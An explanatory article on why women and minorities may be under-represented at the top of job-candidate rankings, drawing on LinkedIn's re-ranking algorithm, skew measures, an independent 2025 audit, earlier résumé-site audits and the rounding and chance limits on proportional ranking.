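# Why under-representation of minority groups at the top of job-candidate rankings may be hard or impossible to remove entirely

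## How are job candidates ranked, and when is a group under-represented at the top?

Candidate-ranking software helps employers decide whom to consider for a job. It searches profiles or applications, scores each person, and lists people from the highest score down. A group is under-represented at the top when it holds a smaller fraction of the top positions than of the whole list. For example, women are under-represented at the top if they make up 30% of the people a search finds but only 20% of those on the first page.

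After a trial in 2018, LinkedIn began using candidates' gender to re-order its recruiter search results. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025), an independent audit, still found women under-represented in the early positions of many searches. The auditors also argued that such a gap may be hard, and in some cases impossible, to remove entirely. How far that argument holds depends on how candidates are ranked and how a gap is defined.

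### One search, from query to page

LinkedIn reports that more than 5.7 million recruiting professionals at 1.1 million companies use its Recruiter product. A recruiter types in job titles and skills, and perhaps a location and a minimum number of years in management. Scoring every member against every query would take too much computation, so the system works in stages.

To rank candidates, a search engine first matches the query against members' job titles, skills and employment history, and retrieves a subset of members called the candidate pool. A group's pool share is its fraction of that pool, which may be quite different from its share of the site's membership or of the workforce. The detailed, job-specific searches in the audit returned pools of about 70 to 1,000 people, and 1,000 was the most that the auditors' subscription would show.

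A machine-learned model then scores everyone in the pool, commonly from 0 to 1. Behzad and colleagues write that LinkedIn's score combines an estimate of whether the person is qualified with an estimate of whether they will respond. The second estimate matters commercially because recruiters have little use for people who never answer, and LinkedIn tracks how often candidates accept recruiters' messages. As a result, a strong candidate with a low predicted chance of replying can rank below a weaker one who seems likely to reply.

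Models of this kind learn from past examples and can pick up misleading patterns from them. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) give a toy example in *Fairness in Ranking* with eight university applicants. Among six drawn at random for training, every man happens to rank above every woman, so a model trained on those six may rank a man above a better-qualified woman. They also point out that, unlike in a pass-or-fail test, one person can move up in a ranking only if someone else moves down.

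Some systems show candidates in score order. LinkedIn added a re-ranking step, described in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* by its employees Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019). For every position k, the step aims to keep each group's count among the first k people between a minimum and a maximum, which are the group's target share times k, rounded down and up. The algorithm fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that group's best-scoring remaining member. Otherwise, it goes to the best-scoring remaining person from any group that has not reached its maximum. With a target of 30% women, a woman must appear by position 4, a second by position 7 and a third by position 10, whatever the scores.

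Finally, the recruiter sees the result in pages of 25.

This account rests on LinkedIn's older publications, as the auditors acknowledge, and parts of the system may have changed. The basic sequence seems to have lasted, at least in LinkedIn's job search, which shows jobs to members rather than members to recruiters. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) describes how that search retrieves a broad pool of jobs and then ranks them, now using a small language model to score them. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, report that systems for recommending candidates also increasingly use large language models. These models have their own order effect, because their answers can depend on where an option appears in the input.

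### Why the first page matters most

People who use ranked lists give more attention to items near the top, a tendency known as position bias. Zehlike and colleagues report that attention falls either geometrically or logarithmically with rank. One common convention gives position i a weight of 1/log₂(i + 1), so position 1 has a weight of 1, position 3 a weight of 1/2, and position 25 a weight of about 1/5. Researchers have not agreed on how steeply the weights should fall, so these figures are more a modelling choice than a measurement.

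The real effect of position is hard to measure because people at the top of a list receive more contacts partly because of their position and partly because they may be better. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes how an online marketplace for hiring professionals separated the two by shuffling its results at random. Position still had a large effect, which fell sharply over the first few places and was almost flat between positions 11 and 19, with a small rise at position 10, the bottom of the first page. But the effect was much smaller than the company had estimated from unshuffled data, which is a reason to be careful with figures from ordinary click logs.

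Recruiters look further down a ranked list than casual web searchers do and spend longer on it, according to research reviewed in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2025). A candidate's position still influences them, particularly when they are short of time or have too much to read, and a corporate job posting often draws more than 200 applications.

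Users' trust in the ranking adds to the effect. They tend to assume that the system has put the most suitable people first, so they treat a high rank as evidence of quality, even though a list without ties must put one of two equally suitable people above the other. For all these reasons, a surplus of women on page four does little to make up for a shortage on page one.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose a search retrieves 200 candidates, 60 women and 140 men. Women's pool share is 30%, so parity on a first page of 25 would mean 0.30 × 25 = 7.5 women. Say the page shows 5 women instead.

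| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the pool | 60 | 140 |
| Pool share | 30% | 70% |
| Number on the first page | 5 | 20 |
| Share of the first page | 20% | 80% |
| Skew@25 | −0.41 | +0.13 |
| Rate of reaching the first page | 8.3% | 14.3% |

Skew@k, a measure that Geyik and colleagues introduced, compares a group's share of the first k positions (the top k) with its target share, which here is its pool share:

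Skew@k = ln(share of the top k ÷ target share)

For women this gives ln(0.20 ÷ 0.30) = −0.41. Zero is parity, and a negative value means under-representation. Raising e to this power gives about 0.67, so women have two-thirds of the places that parity would give them. The logarithm puts doubling and halving at equal distances from zero, at +0.69 and −0.69. The 2019 paper prints −0.3 for a halved share, which is the base-10 value. The measure is undefined when a group is wholly absent, since zero has no logarithm. It also magnifies gaps for small groups, so the same two and a half places move women's skew by 0.41 and men's by only 0.13.

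MinSkew@k is the lowest Skew@k among all the groups in one ranking, in this case −0.41. The shares of all groups add up to one, so one group can be over-represented only if another is under-represented, and MinSkew@k can never rise above zero. When an auditor averages it over many searches, a shortage of women in one search and a shortage of men in the next both lower the average rather than cancel out.

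The selection-rate ratio instead compares each group's chance of reaching the top. Five of 60 women do so, or 8.3%, against 20 of 140 men, or 14.3%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.58. American employers have long judged such ratios by the four-fifths rule of thumb, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The page with 5 women falls below that threshold, and so would one with 6, at 0.74, but a page with 7 would pass, at 0.91.

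The rule of thumb comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, and its official standing is in doubt. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination laws, has moved to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. The calculation is still a useful measure whatever happens to the guidelines. However, it was designed for selection decisions, and appearing on a page of search results is only a step towards one.

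"Minority" should be read loosely here. Zehlike and colleagues use "protected group" for a minority or historically disadvantaged group, usually women or ethnic minorities. The relevant group in any one ranking is the one that has the smaller share of the pool or is placed lower, and this varies by occupation. Behzad and colleagues found that women were under-represented early in the results for software developers, civil engineers and construction managers, while men were under-represented for human resources managers and interior designers.

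### Three fairness rules

A measure gives the size of a gap. Whether the gap is unfair depends on a rule, and three rules recur in the debate.

Demographic parity requires that every group reach the top at the same rate:

P(top k | woman) = P(top k | man)

Equal opportunity requires that qualified members of every group reach the top at the same rate:

P(top k | qualified woman) = P(top k | qualified man)

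Calibration requires that a given score mean the same expected outcome whichever group the candidate belongs to:

P(success | score s, woman) = P(success | score s, man), for every score s

In the example, demographic parity means 7.5 women on the first page. Then 12.5% of each group would reach that page, Skew@25 would be zero for both groups, and the selection-rate ratio would be 1. Parity is therefore the same point on all three measures, which differ only in how they express the distance from it.

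An equal-opportunity target also depends on who is qualified. Suppose that 100 of the 200 candidates are qualified, 25 of them women, and that the first page shows only qualified people. The target then falls to 6.25 women. LinkedIn avoided having to assess qualifications separately by treating everyone who meets the recruiter's search criteria as qualified. On that assumption, the equal-opportunity target is the group's share of the pool, and Geyik and colleagues describe their system this way, though they concede that the mapping is rough. They use "demographic parity" for a target based on all candidates, regardless of the search. The same 30% target can therefore be called equal opportunity or demographic parity, depending on whether one believes that the retrieval stage has already selected the qualified candidates, and a keyword match is fairly weak evidence that it has.

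Calibration requires candidates with the same score to have the same success rate, whatever their group. If success means accepting a recruiter's message, and 40% of men with a certain score accept, then 40% of women with that score should too. Calibration doesn't reserve places for any group, so a system can be perfectly calibrated even when very few women have high scores. This is one reason the rules can conflict.

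### What "cannot be removed" can mean

Some gaps are impossible to remove because candidates can only be counted in whole numbers. If a proportional page would have 7.5 women, the nearest possible pages have 7 or 8, and either leaves one group slightly short. The limit is stricter nearer the top. Among the first three positions, a group's share can only be zero, one third, two thirds or all. Better data or a better model would not change this. But rounding does not explain a page with 5 women when 7 or 8 were possible.

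Other gaps can be removed, but only by doing worse on another goal. To raise the number of women on the page from 5 to 8, the system has to replace three men with three women. If the men scored 0.70 each and the women 0.66, the page's total score drops by 0.12. If the scores understate the women's prospects, the recruiter may lose nothing, and the swap may even improve the page. If the scores are accurate, someone has to make a value judgment about how much predicted fit to give up for a more balanced page.

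Other gaps could be closed in principle, but the platform is not allowed to correct them or cannot detect them. To re-rank candidates by group, a platform must know each candidate's group and be allowed to use that information. Anti-discrimination law can prevent it from using sex or race to order candidates, even to correct an imbalance. Platforms also often lack the information. Behzad and colleagues note that only about 6% of LinkedIn's members in the United States have reported their race or ethnicity through its survey. A change in the law or a more complete survey could remove these barriers without changing the ranking method.

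## What have audits measured at the top of real candidate rankings?

Company and independent studies of real candidate rankings have reached different results. LinkedIn reported in 2019 that re-ranking had almost eliminated gender gaps from its recruiter search. Outside researchers who searched LinkedIn in 2025 found that women were under-represented on the first page of results. An earlier study of three résumé sites found a small advantage for men over women with similar résumés.

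### LinkedIn's own test

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn tried out its re-ranking step on hundreds of thousands of recruiters. A randomly chosen half saw re-ranked results, while the other half saw candidates in score order. Geyik and colleagues report four outcomes:

| | Score order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew@100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
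| Messages that recruiters sent | baseline | within 1% of baseline |
| Messages that candidates accepted | baseline | within 1% of baseline |

A search counted as representative if neither gender fell below its minimum count at any position in the list. This test is demanding because a single shortfall fails the whole search. But the re-ranking step enforces the same rule, so the rise to 95% mainly shows that the software worked as intended.

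The average MinSkew shows the size of the change more clearly. If the logarithm is natural, −0.259 means that the worse-off gender typically had about 77% of its proportional share of the first 100 places. With re-ranking, it had about 99%. Geyik and colleagues report similar results for the top 25 and top 50.

Recruiters sent about as many messages with re-ranking as without it, and candidates accepted about as many, so the more balanced lists had no detectable commercial cost. LinkedIn then extended re-ranking to all Recruiter users worldwide. However, the published figures combine messages to men and women, and they don't show whether women heard from more recruiters as a result or whether employers hired more of them.

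LinkedIn also used its own inferences of each candidate's gender, both to re-rank the lists and to measure the outcome. If it had mistaken some women for men, the error would have affected both steps, so these results would not show it. An outside check with separate gender labels could reveal such errors.

### An audit from outside

Behzad and colleagues, from Stony Brook University, the University of Southern California and Princeton, carried out such a check without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge. They used Recruiter Lite, which costs $170 a month, because they could not get the full Recruiter product. LinkedIn sells the full product to established companies, after a meeting with a representative, for what the auditors estimated to be many thousands of dollars per recruiter per year.

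Recruiter Lite shows a subscriber at most 2,000 different candidates a day and identifies only people within three steps of the subscriber in LinkedIn's network of connections. The auditors estimate that this group includes about 4.5 million people. Anyone further away appears in the results as an anonymous "LinkedIn Member", and the auditors left these candidates out of their data.

Between December 2024 and May 2025, the auditors collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches. Forty were general searches for a job title, such as pharmacist or civil engineer, in the New York area. The auditors recorded the first 200 results for these searches.

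The other 38 searches were for specific positions. To make them realistic, the auditors picked job advertisements at random from LinkedIn, had an OpenAI model turn the requirements into a detailed query, and narrowed the query by hand until it returned fewer than 1,000 people. This let them go through the whole list and calculate women's share of the pool directly. They repeated most searches over five days. They avoided opening candidates' profiles because LinkedIn adjusts later results based on what a recruiter clicks on.

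Hidden candidates took up 125 of the first 200 places for carpenters and 93 for retail salespeople, but none for software developers. The auditors excluded from their main analyses any search with more than 15% hidden candidates, so the results mostly describe professional and office jobs.

The team inferred gender from first names, using US Social Security records to find the more common gender for each name. For names not in the records, they used two commercial services, which left 2.3% of candidates unlabelled. Two of the auditors then labelled 5,700 profiles by hand, using full names and any photographs, and their labels matched the automatic ones 95% of the time. Nobody asked the candidates their gender, so this compares one set of guesses with another. Still, errors of this size are unlikely to have produced the gap. If they are random, they make the two groups look more alike and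 the gap look smaller.

Race was much harder to infer. The auditors used software that assigns people to one of four categories from their first and last names. On a sample of 400 people, it agreed with the auditors' own judgments only 65.5% of the time. Reducing the categories to two, non-Hispanic white and everyone else, raised agreement to 72%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

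### The gender gap on the first four pages

In nearly all of the position-specific searches that they analysed, the auditors found that women had less than their pool share of the first page. They also estimated the average MinSkew at the end of each of the first four pages, using 328 measurements from 72 searches:

| Top k | Average MinSkew@k | 95% confidence interval | Worse-off gender's share, relative to parity |
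|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.360 | −0.418 to −0.302 | 70% |
| 50 | −0.278 | −0.338 to −0.217 | 76% |
| 75 | −0.247 | −0.309 to −0.185 | 78% |
| 100 | −0.213 | −0.273 to −0.152 | 81% |

MinSkew also counts shortages of men, so the first row does not mean that women had 70% of the places they should have had. Women's average skew on the first page was −0.144 in the position-specific searches, or about 87% of parity, and −0.253 in the general ones, or about 78%. Men's averages were slightly above zero. Random orderings of the same candidates also gave women a negative average, but one closer to zero.

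Results varied a lot between searches, and in some, women had more than their share of the top places. The auditors found no link between the size of the skew and women's share of the pool. They noticed sudden dips and peaks around positions 25, 50 and 75, where one page ends and the next begins. They suggest that LinkedIn may tune its rankings at those points, but they could not confirm this.

The cleanest data came from 12 searches in which fewer than 1% of the candidates were hidden. The auditors reported that women were consistently the worse-off gender in these searches, and correcting for whole-number rounding did not remove the gap. All but one of the searches were for jobs in technology, data or digital design, such as software engineer or AI researcher, so they are good evidence about those jobs but rather poor evidence about the labour market in general.

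In the wider set of searches, hidden candidates may have made the gap look larger than it was. In position-specific searches, women's average share of the first 25 places was 4.6 percentage points below their target, and men's was 1.1 points below theirs. Both can fall short only if other candidates fill the remaining places. These candidates, who were probably hidden or had no gender label, seem to have taken up about 6% of the page. If the auditors calculated MinSkew on the same basis, a ranking that balanced men and women perfectly would still have scored about −0.06. That is more than a quarter of the −0.213 at position 100, but only a sixth of the −0.360 at position 25.

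The gap narrowed lower in the list. From their charts, the auditors conclude that there was "essentially no gender skew" by the third or fourth page. Their averages show this clearly only in the general searches, where women's shortfall was 3 percentage points larger than men's at position 25 and the difference had vanished by position 100. In the position-specific searches, the difference fell only from 3.5 points to 3.1.

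Behzad and colleagues take the narrowing as a sign that LinkedIn probably still re-ranks candidates by gender. This evidence seems fairly weak, because some narrowing must occur under any ranking method. Of the eight searches the auditors chose for having few hidden candidates, six returned only 111 to 166 people. The first 100 positions in such a list include more than half of the pool, and by the last position each group's share must equal its share of the pool.

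### Can the two LinkedIn results be compared?

The auditors compare their estimates with −0.011, the average that LinkedIn reported for the top 100 after re-ranking. All four estimates are far lower. The test statistics in their table match a comparison with zero instead, which is a poor test because almost any real ranking falls below zero. This error doesn't affect the conclusion, since −0.011 also lies well outside all four confidence intervals.

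The lists in the audit were therefore probably less balanced than those LinkedIn described. They also don't look like what LinkedIn's 2019 algorithm would have produced from the auditors' pools and gender labels. In a pool with 30% women, for example, that algorithm would put at least 7 women on the first page, for a skew of about −0.07 at worst.

It is much less clear why the two results differ. One possible reason is that they describe different products almost seven years apart. LinkedIn's figure averages the searches recruiters actually made with the full Recruiter product, whereas the auditors chose their own searches and ran them in Recruiter Lite. The auditors acknowledge that their searches may not reflect what recruiters usually look for, and that recruiters often refine a search after seeing the first results.

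Hidden candidates could also account for part of the difference. LinkedIn may balance the full list, including people whom a Recruiter Lite subscriber can't identify. If many of the hidden people near the top are women, the visible part of a balanced list will have too few women. Behzad and colleagues reply that subscribers can't contact hidden candidates anyway, so including them doesn't improve the balance in practice. That is a reasonable answer for Recruiter Lite, but it leaves open what users of the full product see. The 12 searches with almost no hidden candidates are better evidence that hidden candidates don't explain the whole difference, because women were under-represented in those searches too.

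The auditors' gender labels may also differ from LinkedIn's. If LinkedIn balances a list perfectly by its own labels and the auditors disagree with 1 label in 20, the list will look slightly unbalanced to them, particularly on the first page, where one or two people make a visible difference.

The base-10 value in the 2019 paper's worked example also casts some doubt on LinkedIn's figures. If Geyik and colleagues used base 10 for the trial too, their results need multiplying by about 2.3 before anyone can compare them with the audit:

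| MinSkew@100 | If LinkedIn used natural logarithms | If LinkedIn used base 10, converted |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn 2018, score order | −0.259 | −0.596 |
| LinkedIn 2018, re-ranked | −0.011 | −0.025 |
| Audit, 2025 | −0.213 | −0.213 |

The base of the logarithm hardly matters for the auditors' main comparison, since the audit's −0.213 is far below both −0.011 and −0.025. It matters more for judging what may have happened to re-ranking since 2018. If LinkedIn used natural logarithms, the lists in the audit were nearly as unbalanced as LinkedIn's uncorrected lists of 2018, which might suggest that re-ranking had stopped working or did not apply to Recruiter Lite. If it used base 10, the worse-off gender had only 55% of its proportional share in those uncorrected lists, compared with 81% in the audit, so some correction could well have been at work.

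LinkedIn may also have changed its approach. Behzad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by LinkedIn staff that describes looking for remedies that do not need demographic data, and using such data cautiously when justified. The paper also describes "diversity nudges", notices that tell a recruiter when the results include few members of some group and suggest changes to the search filters. The auditors saw none in their searches.

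A more direct way to study the ranking would be to add invented profiles that differ only in gender and compare their ranks. The auditors considered this but had ethical concerns, and LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks also made it difficult. They want LinkedIn to give researchers test accounts that never appear in real recruiters' searches. They also ask for better access to the search tool, documentation of its re-ranking methods, and more detailed statistics on the groups in each region. Without such access, outsiders who measure a gap can't tell which part of the system produced it.

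### Results for race

The audit, the first to examine racial gaps in LinkedIn's recruiter search, found no clear pattern. In the position-specific searches with up to 15% hidden candidates, white candidates were generally under-represented in the upper part of the list but over-represented in the very first positions. In the searches with almost no hidden candidates, some lists favoured white candidates and others favoured everyone else.

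Behzad and colleagues considered MinSkew too sensitive to labelling errors to be reliable for race. In addition, the second category combines Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates, so a surplus of one group could hide even a large shortage of another, such as Black candidates.

### Who stays on the page

How long a candidate stays near the top also matters, because a recruiter may repeat a search over several days. The auditors measured turnover, which they call churn, as the fraction of a group's members in the top k on one day who are no longer there on a later day.

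| Left the top 25 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| General searches, after one day | 39% | 34% |
| General searches, after four days | 81% | 73% |
| Position-specific searches, after one day | 45% | 38% |
| Position-specific searches, after four days | 71% | 66% |

Turnover was high for everyone. After allowing for the number of days between searches, the auditors estimate that it was 7.1 percentage points higher for women than for men in the top 25 and 3.7 points higher in the top 50. They found no significant difference in the top 75 or top 100. The difference in the top 50 seems to come from the general searches, because in the position-specific ones 26% of both women and men had left after one day. The auditors found no significant difference by race at any depth.

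Some turnover is probably deliberate, since recruiters who repeat a search want to see new people. Turnover does not necessarily reduce the number of women on the page, because other women may replace those who leave, but it gives a recruiter less time to notice any one woman. The auditors checked whether women's turnover was higher because there were fewer of them, and found no relationship between turnover and group size. They could not tell whether people had dropped out of the results because they had found jobs or because LinkedIn had reordered the list.

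### Three résumé sites

An earlier audit, *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2018), covered Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder, where recruiters search for résumés. It collected data on 855,000 candidates from searches for 35 job titles in 20 American cities. It examined whether people with similar résumés ranked similarly (individual fairness) and how men and women ranked as groups (group fairness).

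To study individual fairness, the researchers used statistical models to predict a candidate's rank from résumé information and gender, which they estimated from the first name. The résumé information included education, experience, how well the job title matched the search, and how recently the candidate had updated the résumé. They ran 12 models, one for each combination of site (three in all), results (top 100 or top 1,000), and data (the full set or a subset of closely matched men and women).

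The effect favoured men in all 12 versions and was statistically significant in 11, but it was small. Chen and colleagues' estimates imply that a man ranked about 1% to 5% nearer the top than a woman with the same visible qualifications, or less than three places at position 50. By comparison, changing a candidate's job title from no match with the search to a full match could move them from position 50 to about position 20 on Monster or CareerBuilder.

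Raw averages can mislead. On CareerBuilder, men's average position in the top 1,000 was 210 and women's was 248, but among men and women matched on job title, city and qualifications, the averages were 290 and 291. Matching therefore removes most of the raw gap. Some of that gap may reflect the length of the lists, since men and women tend to appear in searches for different jobs, and a person can't rank 248th in a search that returns only 100 people.

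*Análisis jurídico de la discriminación algorítmica en los procesos de selección laboral* (2020), a legal study in Spanish, reports that the audit found a slight gender bias between similar individuals on all three sites and a significant one between groups. Both can be true because men and women can differ as groups in the résumé details that raise a candidate's rank, even if similar people rank almost equally.

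Overall totals can also hide such differences. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) re-examined results from one résumé site, using the 412 lists with at least 100 candidates. Men and women were balanced in the data as a whole, but the mix varied widely between searches. A platform could therefore report equal numbers overall even if few women appeared in searches for well-paid jobs.

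Chen and colleagues also found that none of the three sites used inferred gender as an explicit input to its rankings. The small advantage for men presumably came from other information that differs between men and women and that the researchers' models did not fully capture.

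## How much imbalance do whole numbers and chance produce by themselves?

A ranking can miss parity even if the software has no tendency to favour anyone, because people come in whole numbers and the order of any one list partly reflects luck. In the running example, the pool has 60 women and 140 men, so parity on a first page of 25 would mean 7.5 women, and the page has to miss that target by at least half a place. Luck has a larger effect, since even if the order had nothing to do with gender, the page would miss the target by at least two and a half places about a third of the time.

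### Counting places

Position 1 holds one person, so a group has either all of it or none. A group with 10% of the pool reaches its first whole place at position 10, and a group with 4% reaches it at position 25, the bottom of the first page. For women in the running example, whose pool share is 30%, these are the counts on either side of parity:

| Top k | Women at parity | Rounded down | Rounded up |
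|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 (skew undefined) | 1 (skew +1.20) |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 (skew undefined) | 1 (skew +0.11) |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1 (skew −0.41) | 2 (skew +0.29) |
| 10 | 3 | 3 (skew 0) | 3 (skew 0) |
| 13 | 3.9 | 3 (skew −0.26) | 4 (skew +0.03) |
| 25 | 7.5 | 7 (skew −0.07) | 8 (skew +0.06) |

To allow for this, Behzad and colleagues calculated the smallest skew that any ranking could have at each position. If p is the group's pool share, and ⌊ ⌋ and ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding down and up, then:

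unavoidable skew = the smaller of |ln(⌊kp⌋ ÷ kp)| and |ln(⌈kp⌉ ÷ kp)|

They subtracted this unavoidable amount from the size of the observed skew and kept the sign. For example, a first page with 5 women has an observed skew of −0.405, and removing the unavoidable 0.065 leaves about −0.34.

The auditors applied the correction to the 12 searches with almost no hidden candidates. The pattern in each search stayed the same, and women's skew in the first positions remained well below −0.011, the average LinkedIn had reported for its re-ranked lists. The auditors concluded that a more balanced order was possible even at the very top.

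That conclusion is arithmetically correct, but the correction is stricter than LinkedIn's published rule, which lets a group's count round down at any position. A list with 3 women in the first 13 positions satisfies the rule. Its skew is −0.26, but the correction allows for only 0.03 because 4 women would have been almost exactly right, so the list keeps a corrected skew of −0.24. Rounding of this kind could account for some of the skew that remained in the first few positions after the correction.

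### Why the lower-scoring group gets rounded down

LinkedIn's re-ranking algorithm, which Geyik and colleagues call DetGreedy, uses scores only when no group is about to fall below its minimum. If every woman in the running example scores lower than the men competing for the same places, the algorithm picks men until the minimum for women forces it to pick a woman. This happens at positions 4, 7, 10, 14, 17, 20 and 24, which are the latest positions the rule permits.

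Women in this list meet their target exactly at positions 10, 20, 30 and so on. They fall below it everywhere else, by half a place on average and never by more than 0.9. The target grows further down the list but the shortfall doesn't, so the relative gap shrinks. Women have 23% fewer places than their target at position 13, 13% fewer at position 23, and 3% fewer at position 93.

If the women instead scored higher than the men, the same algorithm would put them at positions 1, 4, 7, 11, 14 and 17, and they would never be below their target. In both cases, the group with the higher scores gains from the rounding.

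Whole numbers don't require this. A rule that always rounded to the nearest whole number would put women at positions 2, 5, 9, 12, 15 and 19. The number of women would sometimes be above the target and sometimes below it, but never by more than half a place. Behzad and colleagues summarise DetGreedy as always choosing from the most under-represented group, which would have roughly this effect with two groups. The published algorithm works differently, and in the running example it puts the first woman at position 4 instead of position 2.

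On the first page, the rule allows women no fewer than 7 places instead of 7.5, a skew of −0.07. The audit's average MinSkew there was −0.360, about five times as large. Rounding down affects small groups more. A group with 15% of the pool could have 3 places instead of 3.75, a skew of −0.22. But rounding down could produce −0.360 on the first page only if the group made up less than 12% of the pool, and the audit's −0.213 at position 100 only if it made up less than 5%. LinkedIn's own −0.011 at position 100 is about what rounding would leave, since it is equivalent to being half a place short of 45.

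### More than two groups

With more groups, two of them can be due a member at the same position. Suppose two groups each make up 40% of a pool and two others make up 10% each, and the best candidates from the two small groups have the highest scores. DetGreedy puts those candidates in positions 1 and 2. At position 3, both large groups are due their first member (0.4 × 3 = 1.2), but only one can have it. Geyik and colleagues proved that DetGreedy always meets the minimums with two or three groups but can miss them with four or more. In their simulations, which used a million artificial rankings for each number of groups from two to ten, DetGreedy missed the minimums more often as the number of groups rose.

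They designed another algorithm, DetConstSort, to avoid the problem. It counts forward until some group's minimum goes up, then puts that group's best remaining candidate in the next empty place. The candidate then moves up past anyone with a lower score, unless this would push that person beyond the last position where their group needs them. There is always enough room, because the groups' rounded-down shares of k places can't add up to more than k. DetConstSort therefore meets every group's minimum at every position, however many groups there are. The proof covers only the minimums, so it doesn't rule out a group getting more than its rounded-up share.

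A result from pure mathematics covers both limits. Suppose that several states form a union and choose a chairman from one of them each year. They want each state's total number of chairmen to stay as close as possible to its fair share, not only in the long run but after every single year. This is the chairman assignment problem, and it has the same structure as giving out positions in a ranking. Berthé, Carton and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamical View of Tijdeman's Solution of the Chairman Assignment Problem*, relate how the mathematician Robert Tijdeman published a simple algorithm for it in 1980. With m groups, it keeps every group's count at every position within

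1 − 1/(2m − 2)

of the group's exact share. That is half a place for two groups, three-quarters for three, and about 0.94 for nine. No method can guarantee a smaller maximum for every possible set of shares.

At each position, the algorithm skips any group that is already too far ahead. Among the rest, it chooses the group that must receive its next place soonest to avoid falling too far behind. In *Weighted Chairman Assignment and Flow-Time Scheduling*, Liu and Reis (2025) extended the method to cases where some places count for more than others. The same limit holds there, scaled in proportion to the largest weight.

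Because the difference is always less than one, each group's count must equal its exact share rounded down or up. So whole numbers never force a group to be a full place short, however many groups there are. Tijdeman's algorithm doesn't use scores to choose between groups, but a platform can use scores and still get the guarantee. In *Fair Rank Aggregation*, Chakraborty, Das and colleagues give a fast algorithm that takes any ranking and finds the closest one that keeps every group between its minimum and maximum at every position. The closest ranking is the one that changes the relative order of the fewest pairs of candidates. When the targets are pool shares, Tijdeman's theorem ensures that a ranking within these limits exists.

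The guarantee applies to counts from the top of the list, not to each page separately. In positions 26 to 50, a group could be nearly two places off its target if it were nearly one place above target on the first page and nearly one place below target across the first two pages combined. Liu and Reis show that no method can keep every stretch of a list within one place of its targets, at least when groups' target shares may change from one position to the next.

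A shortfall of less than one place can still exclude a small group completely, and groups quickly become small when a platform combines attributes. If women make up 30% of a pool of 200 and an ethnic minority makes up 10%, the pool might contain only six women from that minority, or 3%. Their proportional share of a 25-place first page is 0.75 of a place, and their first guaranteed place is at position 34. Three categories for gender and three for age make nine groups, and with more than 25 groups, the first page can't include someone from each.

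A simpler approach is to balance gender and ethnicity separately, but the list might then meet both targets without including any minority women. Merging the smaller groups can also leave one of them under-represented. In an invented example from *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2022), older Black and younger white credit applicants each have a target of 30%, and the ranking treats them as one group with a target of 60%. Three older Black applicants reach the top ten, but only one younger white applicant does, in ninth place, because the scores understate younger white applicants' merits more. The paper also notes that if a group has too few members to fill its minimum, any ranking must under-represent it.

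### What a random order looks like

If scores have no connection with gender, then the order of men and women in the list is as good as random. The imbalance in a random order is therefore a baseline for judging real rankings. The chance of finding exactly y women in the top k of the running example is

P(y women) = C(60, y) × C(140, k − y) ÷ C(200, k)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r people from n. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing people from a pool without putting them back.

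According to this formula, no woman appears in the top 10 in 2.6% of random orders. For a group of 20 people in the same pool of 200, the figure is 34%, and such a group is missing from the whole first page 6% of the time. On the first page, women do as follows:

| Women on the first page | Probability | Worse-off gender | MinSkew@25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 7.6% | Women | −0.63 or lower |
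| 5 | 10.0% | Women | −0.41 |
| 6 | 15.1% | Women | −0.22 |
| 7 | 18.2% | Women | −0.07 |
| 8 | 17.6% | Men | −0.03 |
| 9 | 14.0% | Men | −0.09 |
| 10 or more | 17.5% | Men | −0.15 or lower |

The page with 5 women, used earlier to introduce the measures, is weak evidence of bias because a random order would produce 5 or fewer women about 18% of the time. The four-fifths rule of thumb also gives many false alarms on a page this short. Women fall below the threshold in 33% of random orders and men in 31%, so the rule would flag nearly two-thirds of random orders for one gender or the other.

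Repeated searches help distinguish luck from a persistent tendency, because luck evens out. If ten separate searches of such pools each put 5 women on the first page, the total would be 50, compared with 75 at parity. Random ordering would produce a total that low far less than once in a thousand attempts.

### Testing a list against chance

The best-known formal test based on this reasoning is FA\*IR (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017). It compares a ranking with what would happen if a biased coin decided, at each position, whether the next person came from the protected group. With a target of 30%, the coin would pick that group 30% of the time. The test rejects a ranking if, at any position, the group's running count is so low that the coin would rarely produce it.

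Suppose that "rarely" means 10% of the time or less. The probability of six men in a row is 0.7⁶, or 11.8%, so the test accepts a list that begins with six men. The probability of seven in a row is 8.2%, so the first woman must appear by position 7. The second must appear by position 12. DetGreedy would require them by positions 4 and 7. FA\*IR is more lenient because it rejects a list only if the shortage is too large to be luck. It re-ranks candidates only as far as necessary to pass the test.

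Each check has up to a 10% chance of rejecting a fair list, and a list of 100 gets 100 checks, one at each position, so the chance that a fair list fails at least one is much higher than 10%. Standard corrections for independent tests would be too strict, because a list with few women by position 20 will probably also have few by position 21. FA\*IR instead calculates the exact probability that a fair list fails at least one check, and lowers the threshold for each check until that probability is 10%. With a 30% target, the threshold is 2.2% for a list of 100 and about 1% for a list of 1,000.

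The required counts are whole numbers, so they jump as the threshold changes, and the overall error rate jumps with them. In lists of 40 people with targets of 10% to 40%, the paper found no threshold that gave an error rate of exactly 10%.

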